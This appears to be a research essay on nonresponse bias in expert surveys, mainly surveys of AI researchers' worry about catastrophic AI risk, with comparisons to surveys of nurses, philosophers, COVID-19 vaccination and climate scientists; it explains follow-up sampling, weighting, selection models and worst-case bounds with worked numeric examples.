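Suppose a team invites 10,000 researchers and 1,500 (15%) answer, of whom 600 (40%) are worried. The team then picks 400 of the other 8,500 at random, all of whom answer, and finds that 100 (25%) are worried. The estimate for the field is (0.15 × 40%) + (0.85 × 25%), or about 27%.

The follow-up also provides the selection ratio *k*, which the original survey could not. If 25% of the 8,500 nonrespondents are worried, the field has about 2,725 worried researchers. Of these, 22% answered the first request, compared with 12% of unworried researchers, so *k* is about 1.8.

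Each follow-up answer represents about 21 researchers, so chance affects the result more than in the original survey. The margin of error is 3.6 points, compared with 2.5 for the original 40%. The larger margin is worth accepting because the original figure was 13 points too high.

Getting everyone in the second sample to answer is difficult. If only 60% of them do, the team has information about 66% of the field (the original 15%, plus 60% of the other 85%), leaving 34% unobserved. If a quarter of the new respondents are worried, the formula still gives 27%, but the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 53%.

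Large American household surveys have often gotten answers from fewer than 60% of the people they followed up. Tom Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, describes two earlier surveys in which the figure was about 40%. In the 2004 survey, people who answered only in the second phase were more likely than first-phase respondents to have a college degree, a full-time job and a high income, and to be Democrats. The two groups did not differ significantly by sex, race or marital status.

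### A follow-up that reached 91%

A survey of American nurses shows that much higher rates are possible, even on a contested subject. *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Herbert Smith, 2009) describes a mail survey sent to about 100,000 nurses in California and 65,000 in Pennsylvania about their working conditions. California had just passed a disputed law on the number of nurses per patient. The response rates were 27% in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. Smith's team then chose 1,300 nonrespondents at random, and 91% of them answered. Smith attributes the higher rate to payments and, above all, a shorter questionnaire.

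The nonrespondents differed demographically from the original respondents. In California, 10.6% of them were men, compared with 6.0% of the original respondents, and 52.7% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 59.9%. Yet the two groups rated their hospitals identically in both California and Pennsylvania. They also reported the same level of burnout in California, though the nonrespondents reported slightly more in Pennsylvania. If Smith's team had compared only demographics, it might well have concluded that its hospital ratings were biased.

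Double sampling can make estimates much less precise even when it finds no bias. For the hospital ratings, its estimates were more than four times less precise than the original survey's. Smith would have preferred to know beforehand whether there was any bias, but he could find out only by doing the follow-up.

### Asking a single question

If a shorter questionnaire helps, the next step is to email nonrespondents only the most important question, since a researcher who won't complete a 16-minute survey may still answer an email that takes one minute.

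However, a question may get different answers when it is asked alone. ESPAI respondents reached the extinction question after many others about AI's progress and effects. If nonrespondents who saw only that question gave lower numbers, the lack of earlier questions could be the reason. Surveyors can check for this by sending only that question to a random part of the original list from the start.

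Short surveys can also get few responses. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent AI experts four questions about AI and three about themselves. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 71 of the 100 most-cited AI authors did not respond.

### Late respondents as stand-ins

The cheapest way to study the opinions of people who did not answer is to compare people who answered at once with those who answered only after reminders. This method assumes a "continuum of resistance", in which everyone invited can be ranked by how much effort it takes to get an answer from them. People who answer late would then be the closest to those who never answer.

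Armstrong and Overton (1977), in *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys*, took published mail surveys that had sent several rounds of requests and used the change between the first two rounds of replies to predict the third. Among 63 items with a significant bias, they predicted the direction correctly for 89%. They also asked three professors to guess the direction from a description of each survey. The professors relied mainly on the assumption that people interested in a subject answer more readily. Where the professors' consensus agreed with the trend between the first two rounds, the prediction was wrong for one item out of 39.

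Extrapolation also predicted the size of the bias fairly well. On items with a prior reason to expect bias, it cut the average error from 4.8% to between 2.5% and 3.3%, depending on the method. Armstrong and Overton concluded that the choice of method hardly mattered.

It matters a great deal when the response rate is low. Suppose 9% of researchers answer the first email, and 42% of those who do are worried. Reminders bring in another 6%, of whom 37% are worried, so 40% of all respondents are worried. The next table shows the results of applying Armstrong and Overton's three methods to this example.

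| Assumption about nonrespondents | Worried nonrespondents | Estimate for the field |
|---|---|---|
| They resemble the average person who answered after a reminder | 37% | 37% |
| They resemble the very last person to answer, if the trend is a straight line | 35% | 36% |
| The straight line continues to the middle of the nonrespondents | 7% | 12% |

The surveys that Armstrong and Overton used for this test had high response rates, averaging 92% in one group and 60% in the other after three rounds, so they never had to extrapolate far. With a 15% response rate, analysts must extrapolate the trend to the other 85% of the sample, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the trend continues among people who did not answer.

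A more basic limitation of their test is that the people in the third round eventually answered, so it mostly shows that late respondents resemble even later ones. Armstrong and Overton found one study with data on its complete sample. Extrapolation cut the error there from about 10% to under 2%, but the study covered only four questions. They also acknowledge that many earlier researchers had concluded that valid estimates were impossible.

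The continuum of resistance is least plausible for people who object to a survey. A researcher who answers the fourth email was probably busy when the first three arrived, but someone who thinks the survey is nonsense will not answer any of them and may be annoyed by the reminders. Comparing early and late replies can therefore reveal bias from lack of time or mild lack of interest, but it will tend to miss bias from refusals on principle. Opinions can also change between the first email and the last, especially when AI is in the news every day.

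Armstrong and Overton describe a variant that avoids the timing problem, although they found no studies that had tried it. Surveyors offer randomly chosen groups very different inducements at the same time, then see how the answers change as the response rate rises. AI Impacts' 2023 trial of $50 against no payment was a small version of this. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect.

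### Müller and Bostrom's three extra answers

Müller and Bostrom made one of the few attempts to get opinions from AI experts who had not answered a survey. They had invited four groups to take the survey, which asked, among other things, how likely it was that machines able to do most human jobs would be extremely bad for humanity.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean probability of "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
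|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

The more worried a group was, the higher its response rate. Worry may not be the reason, because the two most responsive groups had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and knew who was writing to them. The uneven response rates still raised the overall mean. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who answered would lower it from 18% to about 12%.

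Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought such machines unlikely, or the whole idea confused, would be less likely to respond. They wrote to the most-cited authors asking for an answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They also said in the letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have put off the same people.

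Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided, and thought that even formulating the questions was biased and a waste of time.

To find out what nonrespondents thought, Müller and Bostrom randomly chose 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors. They pressed each one for an answer by personal email, explaining that it would help in understanding bias. Only three of the 28 answered, one from the conference and two from the most-cited authors.

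The two authors gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level machines by about 2025, compared with their group's median of 2050. The conference participant's date was later than the conference group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that nonrespondents expected later dates, but cautioned that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

Three answers establish almost nothing about the nonrespondents. Two of the three people expected the machines earlier than their group's median. Even if the three were a random sample of all nonrespondents, the 95% confidence interval for the share with such early expectations would run from 9% to 99%. They were not a random sample, because 25 of the 28 people still refused. Among the most-cited authors, the follow-up reduced the unobserved share from 71% to about 63%.

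Müller and Bostrom also compared only the dates. They don't report how likely the three respondents thought a catastrophe was, so the follow-up provides no evidence on whether worried people had been more willing to answer. Dreyfus's refusal is arguably more informative than the three answers, since it leaves little doubt about what he thought.

### Asking people why they declined

In 2024, AI Impacts added a link to its ESPAI emails that let people quickly explain why they did not want to take part. Of the tens of thousands invited, 12 used it. Two of them said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent certain consequences of such research. AI Impacts describes these as advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

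Both motives would tend to keep out people who are less concerned about extinction, which would raise the level of worry in the results. Two of the 12 people (17%) had these motives, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 48%. The 12 had also chosen to explain themselves, and someone with a principled objection is more likely to do that than someone who deletes the email unread. The 17% is therefore probably too high for nonrespondents in general.

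Stated reasons can also mislead in the other direction. Grace points out that people who say they have no time might have made time if they had been more concerned about AI. Asking people who declined what probability they assign to human extinction would be more useful than asking why they declined.

### Public records and the PhilPapers survey

When nonrespondents won't answer anything, surveyors can still look them up, as AI Impacts did for the ESPAI. Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey of philosophers, reported in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), is a good model for doing this with scholars. They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments to answer 30 questions, and 47.2% completed the survey. Anyone else could take it online, and more than 2,000 people did, but Bourget and Chalmers kept these volunteers separate and based their main results on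 the invited group.

The survey team knew only the names and affiliations of the nonrespondents. Using first names to guess people's sex, they estimated that 48% of men and 37.7% of women had responded. Response rates ranged from 41.5% in Canada to 55.6% in Australasia. Correcting for these differences changed every main answer by less than one percentage point.

They also used a database of publications to work out each person's speciality. This is a better check than sex or region because a philosopher's speciality can be closely tied to their opinions. Among respondents who chose between theism and atheism, 21% of specialists in the philosophy of religion chose atheism, compared with 87% of other philosophers. Response rates varied moderately by speciality, from 42.5% in continental philosophy to 65.5% in metaphilosophy, the study of philosophy itself. A similar database would make it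 easier to check whether AI researchers who have published on the risk answer more often than others.

Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to predict the survey's results, and the predictions were typically quite inaccurate. If AI researchers are no better at predicting their colleagues' views, a professor's impression that colleagues aren't worried is poor evidence about the people who did not answer.

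### A follow-up that could settle the question for AI researchers

A follow-up of AI researchers would not have to be very large, but nearly everyone in it would have to answer. The next table is based on a hypothetical survey that 15% of the field answered, with 40% of respondents worried. The team then follows up 500 randomly chosen nonrespondents. In each row, 25% of those who answer the follow-up are worried, so the estimate for the whole field is always 27%.

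| Response to the follow-up | Answers | Margin of error from chance | Share of field still unobserved | Possible true share, ignoring chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, as for Müller and Bostrom | 55 | 10 points | 76% | 8–84% |
| 40%, as in two American household surveys | 200 | 5 points | 51% | 15–66% |
| 60% | 300 | 4 points | 34% | 19–53% |
| 91%, as for the nurses | 455 | 3 points | 8% | 25–33% |

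At a response rate of 91%, the selection ratio *k* would have to be between about 1.4 and 2, whatever the remaining people think. At 60%, it could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9, so worried researchers might not have answered more often.

A follow-up with a 60% response rate would still persuade most people. The worried share fell from 40% among the original respondents to 25% among those who answered the follow-up. If the people who refused both times differ from the second group by no more than 15 points in either direction, the true share is between 22% and 32%, so the original 40% is too high.

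The team should therefore spend its money on a few hundred people instead of emailing thousands again. At $200 per answer, 455 answers would cost $91,000, a little less than the $100,000 that Grace has mentioned for payments to ESPAI respondents. Money alone may not be enough, since Grace found that offering $100 did not help. The team could also telephone people or find them at conferences where they present papers, as long as it contacted only those on the random list.

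The follow-up form should contain one question, worded as in the main survey. It should also have a box for people who think the question has no meaningful answer, so that someone like Dreyfus could say so without giving a number. The invitation would probably get more responses if it came from a group that includes both worried and sceptical researchers, although the evidence that sponsors affect response is weak.

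Two further groups would make the results easier to interpret. The team should ask a few hundred people, chosen at random from the original list, only the single question from the start, to see whether people answer it differently when it is asked alone. The team should also ask some of the original respondents the question again during the follow-up. If their answers have changed since the main survey, the nonrespondents' opinions have probably changed too, and the team should not mistake that change for nonresponse bias.

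## Weighting, statistical models and worst-case bounds

Surveyors who cannot follow up with nonrespondents usually assume that nonrespondents think like respondents who have the same kind of job or live in the same region. They then weight the responses to produce an estimate based on that assumption. Other methods account for the possibility that worried people respond more or less often than similar colleagues, but these methods require an experiment or a different assumption. Worst-case bounds require no assumption about nonrespondents' opinions, so they are very wide.

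### Three ways to weight a survey

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, 70% in universities and 30% in industry. A survey gets 1,500 responses, 80% of them from academics. Among the respondents, 45% of academics and 30% of industry researchers are worried about a risk, so the unweighted result is (0.8 × 45%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 42%.

In post-stratification, surveyors sort respondents into groups, here academics and industry researchers. They calculate the result for each group and average the results according to each group's share of the field, which gives (0.7 × 45%) + (0.3 × 30%) = 40.5%. Each academic therefore counts as 0.875 of a respondent (70 ÷ 80) and each industry researcher as 1.5 (30 ÷ 20).

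Inverse-probability weighting starts from the response rates instead. In this survey, 1,200 of the 7,000 academics answered (17%), as did 300 of the 3,000 industry researchers (10%). Each respondent's weight is one divided by their group's response rate, so an academic represents about 5.8 people and an industry researcher represents 10. The 540 worried academics then represent 3,150 people and the 90 worried industry researchers represent 900, which together is again 40.5% of the field. This method is most useful when surveyors know many traits of each person invited, because a regression can use all of them to predict that person's chance of answering.

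Survey teams use raking when they know how common each trait is in the field but not how the traits combine. They may know that 30% of the field works in industry and 30% works in Asia, but not how many people do both. They weight the responses to match the known figure for one trait, then the other, and repeat until the weighted sample matches both.

| Share of the sample | Academics in Asia | Academics elsewhere | Industry in Asia | Industry elsewhere | All industry | All Asia |
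|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before raking | 15% | 65% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| After matching sector | 13.1% | 56.9% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 30% | 20.6% |
| After matching region | 19.1% | 50.2% | 10.9% | 19.8% | 30.8% | 30% |
| After a second round | 19.3% | 50.7% | 10.7% | 19.3% | 30% | 30% |

Weighting makes the result slightly less precise, because some people's answers count more than others'. In the example with two sectors, the 1,500 weighted answers give an estimate about as precise as 1,410 unweighted ones would.

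### What weighting cannot detect

All three methods assume that answers are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same known traits, whether someone answers does not depend on their opinion. In the example, this requires that 45% of the academics who did not answer are worried, the same share as among those who did. If worried academics are more likely to answer than unworried ones, the answers are missing not at random, and weighting by sector does not remove the resulting bias.

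Suppose worried people in both sectors were twice as likely to answer as their colleagues. Correcting each sector for this selection ratio of 2 gives a worried share of 29% among academics and 18% among industry researchers, or about 26% of the field. The weighted estimate would still be 40.5%, and the error would not be visible in the data, because the weighted sample has exactly the right share of academics. If worried people were instead half as likely to answer, the true share would be 57%, and weighting would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

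*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studied a Norwegian government survey about work during the 2020 lockdown. It linked everyone invited to administrative records, which showed how nonrespondents were doing in the labour market. Respondents and nonrespondents differed substantially, and correcting for many traits did little to reduce the differences. Some widely used weighting methods made the bias worse.

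Weighting works better with traits that are closely related to the opinion being measured. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a blog discussion among statisticians, mentions the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election. Adjusting for how respondents had voted in the previous election would have made the poll much more accurate. A survey of AI researchers could weight by public signs of opinion, such as signatures on open letters.

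### Weighting in surveys of experts

One can estimate the effect of weighting in advance by multiplying the gap in a group's representation by the difference between its answers and everyone else's. In the example, industry researchers are 30% of the field but 20% of respondents, and the two sectors' answers differ by 15 points, so weighting changes the result by 10% of 15, or 1.5 points. Weighting therefore changes a result much only when a group is badly underrepresented and also has very different opinions.

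Adjusting for sex and region barely changed the results of Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers. Weighting Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI experts, by contrast, would lower the mean probability of a catastrophe by about a third, because the four groups surveyed differed greatly in response rates and opinions.

Grace and colleagues describe no weighting in their methods for the 2023 ESPAI. Weighting would probably have changed the results little, because industry researchers, the most underrepresented group, answered much like academics. But a small change would not have been evidence that the survey was unbiased. In the example, weighting also changes the result by only 1.5 points, even when the true share is 26%.

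### The American vaccination surveys

Surveyors can rarely check a weighted result against the truth, but they could during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the adults who had received a first dose, and several surveys asked people whether they had. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count.

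| Survey | Typical number of answers | Main weighting traits | Overestimate by May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | Age, sex, state, education, race | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, party in some rounds | 4 points |

The two big surveys had tiny margins of error around badly wrong estimates. The Axios-Ipsos margins were much wider and included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

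The Household Pulse illustrates the limits of weighting. People with postgraduate degrees made up 26% of its respondents but only about 11% of adults, and they were much more likely to be vaccinated than people with no more than a high school education. Weighting corrected the mix of education levels, yet the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Vaccinated people were probably more likely to answer than unvaccinated people with the same education and race. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political party and living in a rural area, which the survey did not weight on, may explain part of the remaining error.

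Bradley and colleagues separated the effect of weighting from that of recruitment by reweighting one Axios-Ipsos round using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey. The error grew by one point, to about two, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and given tablets and internet access to people who had neither, and this seems to have mattered more than its weights. Small surveys can also be inaccurate, however, as two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked missed the official figure.

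### How many random answers a biased survey is worth

Bradley and colleagues measured the damage with a formula from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. It is an exact version of the covariance formula for bias, using who actually answered instead of each person's probability of answering:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between answering and opinion, *f* is the share of people who answered, and *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how much people differ. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of about *σ* ÷ √*n*. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate as the biased survey:

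equivalent random sample = *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) × 1 ÷ *ρ*²

With a 15% response rate and a correlation of 0.05, this is 0.176 × 400, or about 71. The 2,778 answers to the 2023 ESPAI would then give an estimate about as accurate as one from 71 random answers. The usual margin of error is about two points for 2,778 answers and about 11 for 71.

A correlation as small as 0.05 is easier to judge as a selection ratio. The next table assumes a survey with a 15% response rate in which 40% of respondents are worried, and ignores chance error in the survey itself.

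| Selection ratio *k* | True share worried | Correlation between answering and worry | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 34% | 0.05 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0.08 | 25 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.15 | 8 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.24 | 3 |

The first row requires that 17.5% of worried researchers respond, compared with 13.7% of the rest. What is known about the ESPAI is not enough to rule out a difference that small.

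At lower response rates, an even smaller correlation causes as much error. Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 between answering a large 2016 election survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The correlation is tiny mainly because so few people answer, and it corresponds to Trump voters being about 10% less likely to answer than other voters.

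The Facebook survey received about 250,000 responses a week, but Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 it was equivalent to a random sample of fewer than 10 people. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their paper, objects that the correlation does not account for errors other than sampling bias, and that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. The objection is fair, since a survey that measures a level poorly can still be good enough for something else. But Bradley and colleagues found that the two big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Anyone who relies on an ESPAI trend is therefore also assuming that the bias cancels out between rounds.

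### Selection models

A selection model tries to estimate the link between opinion and answering instead of assuming that there isn't one. In the best-known version, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, each person has an opinion and a level of willingness to answer, and responds if their willingness is high enough. The two may be correlated even among people with the same known traits. If both follow a bell curve, then

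respondents' mean = true mean + *c* × *λ*

The number *c* is larger when opinion and willingness to respond rise together more strongly. *λ* depends only on the response rate, and is 1.55 when 15% of people answer and 0.64 when 60% do.

Suppose 15% of researchers answer, and their mean estimate of the probability of a disaster is 16.2%. The true mean across all researchers could be 16.2% with *c* at zero, or 10% with *c* at 4, and we can't tell which from the survey alone. Now suppose the surveyors also got 60% of a second, similar group to answer, and the mean of those answers was 12.6%. Only a true mean of 10% would fit both results.

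The second group must have a different response rate but the same opinions. Comparing academics with industry researchers would not work, because the two sectors may hold different opinions. Surveyors therefore need something that changes whether people answer without changing what they think, which statisticians call a response instrument. Selection models can produce an estimate without one, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed bell curves. Bailey (2024), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, notes that selection models perform poorly without a response instrument.

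A randomly assigned payment is a natural instrument. Bailey mentions that New York Times/Siena pollsters offered $30 to a random group of people in Wisconsin in 2022. In his own 2019 experiment on an American web panel, he instead lowered the response rate by letting one random group choose between questions about politics, sports, movies and health. In that group, 22% answered the political questions, compared with 61% of the group that was asked about politics in the usual way.

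In the combined sample, 77% of respondents said they were absolutely certain to vote in the next election. Ordinary weighting lowered this to 75%, while Bailey's models lowered it to about 57%, which he considers closer to typical midterm turnout. He found no sign of selection on approval of Trump nationally. Among white Midwesterners, however, he estimated approval at 58%, compared with 43% from ordinary weighting.

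He also found selection in opposite directions within the two parties. The estimated share of white Republicans who strongly approved of Trump was about 49% with weighting and 34% with his model. Among white Democrats, the share who did *not* strongly disapprove of Trump was 13% with weighting and 35% with the model. People with strong views in both parties had apparently been more willing to discuss politics, as selection on interest rather than opinion would produce.

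### What randomised payments can and cannot show

Bailey's method assumes that the instrument affects people with different opinions in the same way. Suppose surveyors invite two random groups of 1,000 researchers each and pay only one of them. In the unpaid group, 250 people answer and 100 of them (40%) are worried. In the paid group, 650 answer and 200 (31%) are worried. The drop from 40% to 31% is good evidence that worried people are more willing than others to answer without payment.

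The model's estimate of the true share is the value at which payment multiplies everyone's odds of answering by the same factor.

| Possible true share | Worried researchers who answer, unpaid and paid | Unworried researchers who answer, unpaid and paid | Effect of payment on the odds of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% and 80% | 20% and 60% | 6 times for both |
| 30% | 33% and 67% | 21% and 64% | 4 times for worried, 6.6 times for unworried |

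The model would estimate 25%. But a true share of 30% fits the same data exactly if payment has less effect on worried researchers. This is plausible, since leverage-salience theory predicts that cash matters less to people who already have another reason to answer. The statistician Sharon Lohr makes the same general point in a comment on Bailey's work, using three models that all fit the data perfectly. *Survey Statistics* also quotes the political scientist Shiro Kuriwaki's warning that with randomised instruments "no leverage comes for free". Bailey replies that ordinary weighting assumes opinion has no effect on answering at all, which may be a stronger assumption.

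A second difficulty is that the payment has to raise the response rate a lot. Suppose 25% of AI researchers are worried, and payment doubles everyone's odds of answering, raising the response rate from 8% to 15%. The worried share of respondents would then fall only from about 42% to 40%. Chance could easily have produced a two-point difference even if the ESPAI team had split its whole 2023 list into paid and unpaid halves, and its payment pilot was far smaller.

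Payments can also attract unrepresentative respondents. In the Norwegian survey, higher payments raised participation, but the additional respondents were even less like the nonrespondents than those who answered for less money were. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. The two groups differed from respondents in opposite directions, and payments can persuade only people who have seen the offer. Both groups probably exist among AI researchers.

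Dutz and colleagues tested existing selection models against the official records, and some produced clearly wrong estimates. Their own model, which used both the random payments and the timing of reminders, came closer to the records. They developed it after seeing how the existing models had failed on the same survey, so it still needs testing on other surveys.

### Trying different selection ratios

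Surveyors without an instrument can still show how the result changes with the selection ratio *k*. The next table shows this for the survey of academics and industry researchers, with each sector corrected for *k* and then weighted by its share of the field.

| *k* in both sectors | Academics worried | Industry researchers worried | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.67 | 55% | 39% | 50% |
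| 1 | 45% | 30% | 40.5% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 22% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 21% | 12.5% | 19% |

If worry changes the chance of answering by a factor of at most 1.5 in either direction, between 31% and 50% of the field is worried. The factor may differ between sectors. If worried academics are twice as likely to answer as their unworried colleagues, but worried industry researchers are half as likely because they fear for their jobs, the true share is 34%.

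The statistician Rod Little suggests also giving each possible value of such an unknown number a probability. If *k* has a 25% chance of being 1, a 50% chance of being 1.5 and a 25% chance of being 2, the average estimate is 32%. This is a reasonable way to combine the possibilities, but the probabilities are a judgment about researchers' behaviour and don't come from the survey, so the table is more useful than the average to readers who disagree about *k*.

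### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski asks what a survey shows if we know nothing about nonrespondents' opinions. Suppose 15% of a field answers and 40% of respondents are worried. The worried respondents make up 0.15 × 40% = 6% of the field. If none of the other 85% are worried, the true share is 6%, and if all of them are, it is 91%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of nonrespondents. Weighting does not narrow this gap, and sending more invitations narrows it only if the response rate rises. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, call weighting "useless" when nothing is known about nonrespondents' preferences.

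Dominitz and Manski apply the idea to a 2024 presidential poll in which about 1.4% of the voters the pollsters called answered. Among respondents who supported one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. They would instead report his support as 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points, to allow for any possible opinion among nonrespondents.

Such a wide range is justified because any narrower one depends on an assumption that can't be checked with the survey data. In the Norwegian survey, the worst-case bounds contained the true value, while some of the more precise methods missed it. The lower bound can also be informative. In the 2023 ESPAI, more than 1,000 researchers, about 6% of everyone contacted, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The claim that only a handful of AI researchers hold this view is therefore false, whatever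 the nonrespondents believe.

But the bounds are a poor description of what anyone should believe. For the true share to be 6%, every worried researcher must have answered the emailed survey, compared with about 10% of unworried ones. For it to be 91%, every unworried researcher must have answered, compared with fewer than 7% of worried ones. Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint of the bounds because it has the smallest possible worst-case error. However, the midpoint can be a poor summary of the responses. With a 15% response rate, it is always between 42.5% and 57.5%, so it would put the share of worried researchers at 42.5% even if no respondent was worried.

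Their method becomes more useful when they add assumptions one at a time. If between 30% and 70% of the poll's nonrespondents support Trump, the margin of error falls from 49.3 points to 19.7. If his support is 0 to 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the estimate of his support becomes 49.5%, plus or minus about five points.

AI surveys could report their results the same way. If 40% of respondents are worried and the share among nonrespondents is within 10 points of that, the true share is between 31.5% and 48.5%, which corresponds to a *k* between about 0.7 and 1.45. A reader who thinks the gap could be as large as 20 points gets a range of 23% to 57%.

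## Surveys of climate scientists

Surveys of climate scientists have had response rates from about 6% to 45%, and many of these rates are little better than those of surveys of AI researchers. Yet few people think nonresponse explains their best-known result, that nearly all climate scientists believe humans are warming the planet. The usual argument is that nonresponse hardly matters when agreement is so lopsided. This argument holds for some climate results, but not for those from broader groups of scientists or those about how much warming to expect.

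### Four surveys about the cause of warming

A well-known 97% figure comes from a survey that Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago published in 2009. They invited Earth scientists, mostly at American universities and research institutions, to answer a survey that took less than two minutes. Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues, in *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming* (2014), surveyed members of the American Meteorological Society (AMS), who include weather forecasters as well as researchers. Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues, in *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (2014), surveyed people who study climate change, including its impacts and ways to limit it. Myers, Doran and colleagues, in *Consensus revisited* (2021), repeated Doran and Zimmerman's survey ten years after it.

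| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Statement about warming | Agreement, all respondents | Agreement, narrower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | 10,257 | 3,146 | 31% | Human activity is a significant factor | 82% | 97% of 77 active climate specialists |
| Stenhouse and colleagues, 2012 | 7,062 | 1,854 | 26% | Mostly human-caused | 52% | 78% of 124 active climate specialists |
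| Verheggen and colleagues, 2012 | about 6,550 | 1,868 | 29% | Greenhouse gases are the largest cause, or tied for largest | about 85% | 90% of those with more than ten papers |
| Myers and colleagues, 2019 | 10,929 | 2,780 | 25% | Mostly human-caused | 91% | 98.7% of 153 confirmed climate experts |

The AMS results are the lowest partly because the question covered the past 150 years, and the evidence for a human cause is much stronger for the past 50. Six members wrote that they would have answered differently about the shorter period. If we also count members who thought humans and nature had contributed equally, or who were unsure of the proportions but saw some human role, agreement rises from 52% to 73% in the whole sample and from 78% to 93% among the specialists.

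Only about 3% of the AMS specialists rejected the mainstream view, saying that the warming was mostly natural or wasn't happening. Most of the rest of the 22% who didn't endorse it thought the causes were about equal or that nobody knew enough to say.

Item nonresponse slightly affects the newest survey. According to LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, the 91% is a share of the 2,548 people who answered the question about the cause of climate change. If none of the other 232 respondents agreed, the figure would be 83%.

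### Agreement among active climate researchers

In all four surveys, agreement rises as the group narrows to people who publish on the climate. Myers and colleagues found 100% agreement among confirmed experts with at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years.

These narrow groups can be very small. Doran and Zimmerman's 97% is 75 people out of 77, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 91% to nearly 100%. Two more specialists took the survey but did not answer that question, and counting them as disagreeing would lower the figure to 95%.

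The response rates of the specialist subgroups are also unknown. Doran and Zimmerman identified specialists from respondents' descriptions of themselves, so nobody knows how many specialists ignored the invitation. Myers and colleagues checked the publications of self-described climate experts, but they could identify those experts only among people who responded. A team could fix this by looking up the publications of everyone on its list, as the PhilPapers team did for philosophers. Still, if specialists were evenly divided, those who agreed would have to be many times more likely to respond than those who disagreed to produce 97% agreement.

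The rise in agreement has two possible explanations. One is that specialists know the evidence better, and the evidence points to human influence on the climate. The other is that students who doubt this influence may choose a different subject, have trouble publishing, or leave the field, so that the remaining specialists agree with each other regardless of the evidence.

The selection ratio applies to careers as well as surveys. For selection alone to raise agreement from 82% to 97%, Earth scientists who accept the human role in climate change would have to be about eight times as likely as those who don't to become active climate specialists. That would be strong selection, but it is possible because people choose their own subjects. The wider group isn't a neutral baseline either. It includes economic geologists, who study ores and fuels and had the lowest agreement of any field in the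 2009 survey, at 47%.

The AMS survey has some evidence for each reading. Expertise was associated with acceptance of human-caused warming even among members with similar politics and similar beliefs about what climate scientists think. But it was a weaker predictor than politics, and the strongest predictor was how many climate scientists a member thought accepted human-caused warming. Stenhouse and colleagues suggest that scientists take cues from their peers just as other people do. Comparing the predictors this way may understate the effect of expertise, because people who work in a field also learn what their colleagues think.

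Later changes in opinion fit the expertise reading better. Agreement among all the Earth scientists rose from 82% to 91%, even though the 2019 statement was stronger. Among meteorologists it rose from 64% to 91%, although the earlier figure came from only 36 people. If specialists agreed only because the field had filtered out dissenters, outsiders would have no particular reason to adopt their view. However, the outsiders may have deferred to the specialists instead of weighing the evidence. Surveying the same people at the start of their doctorates and again ten years later could separate learning from filtering.

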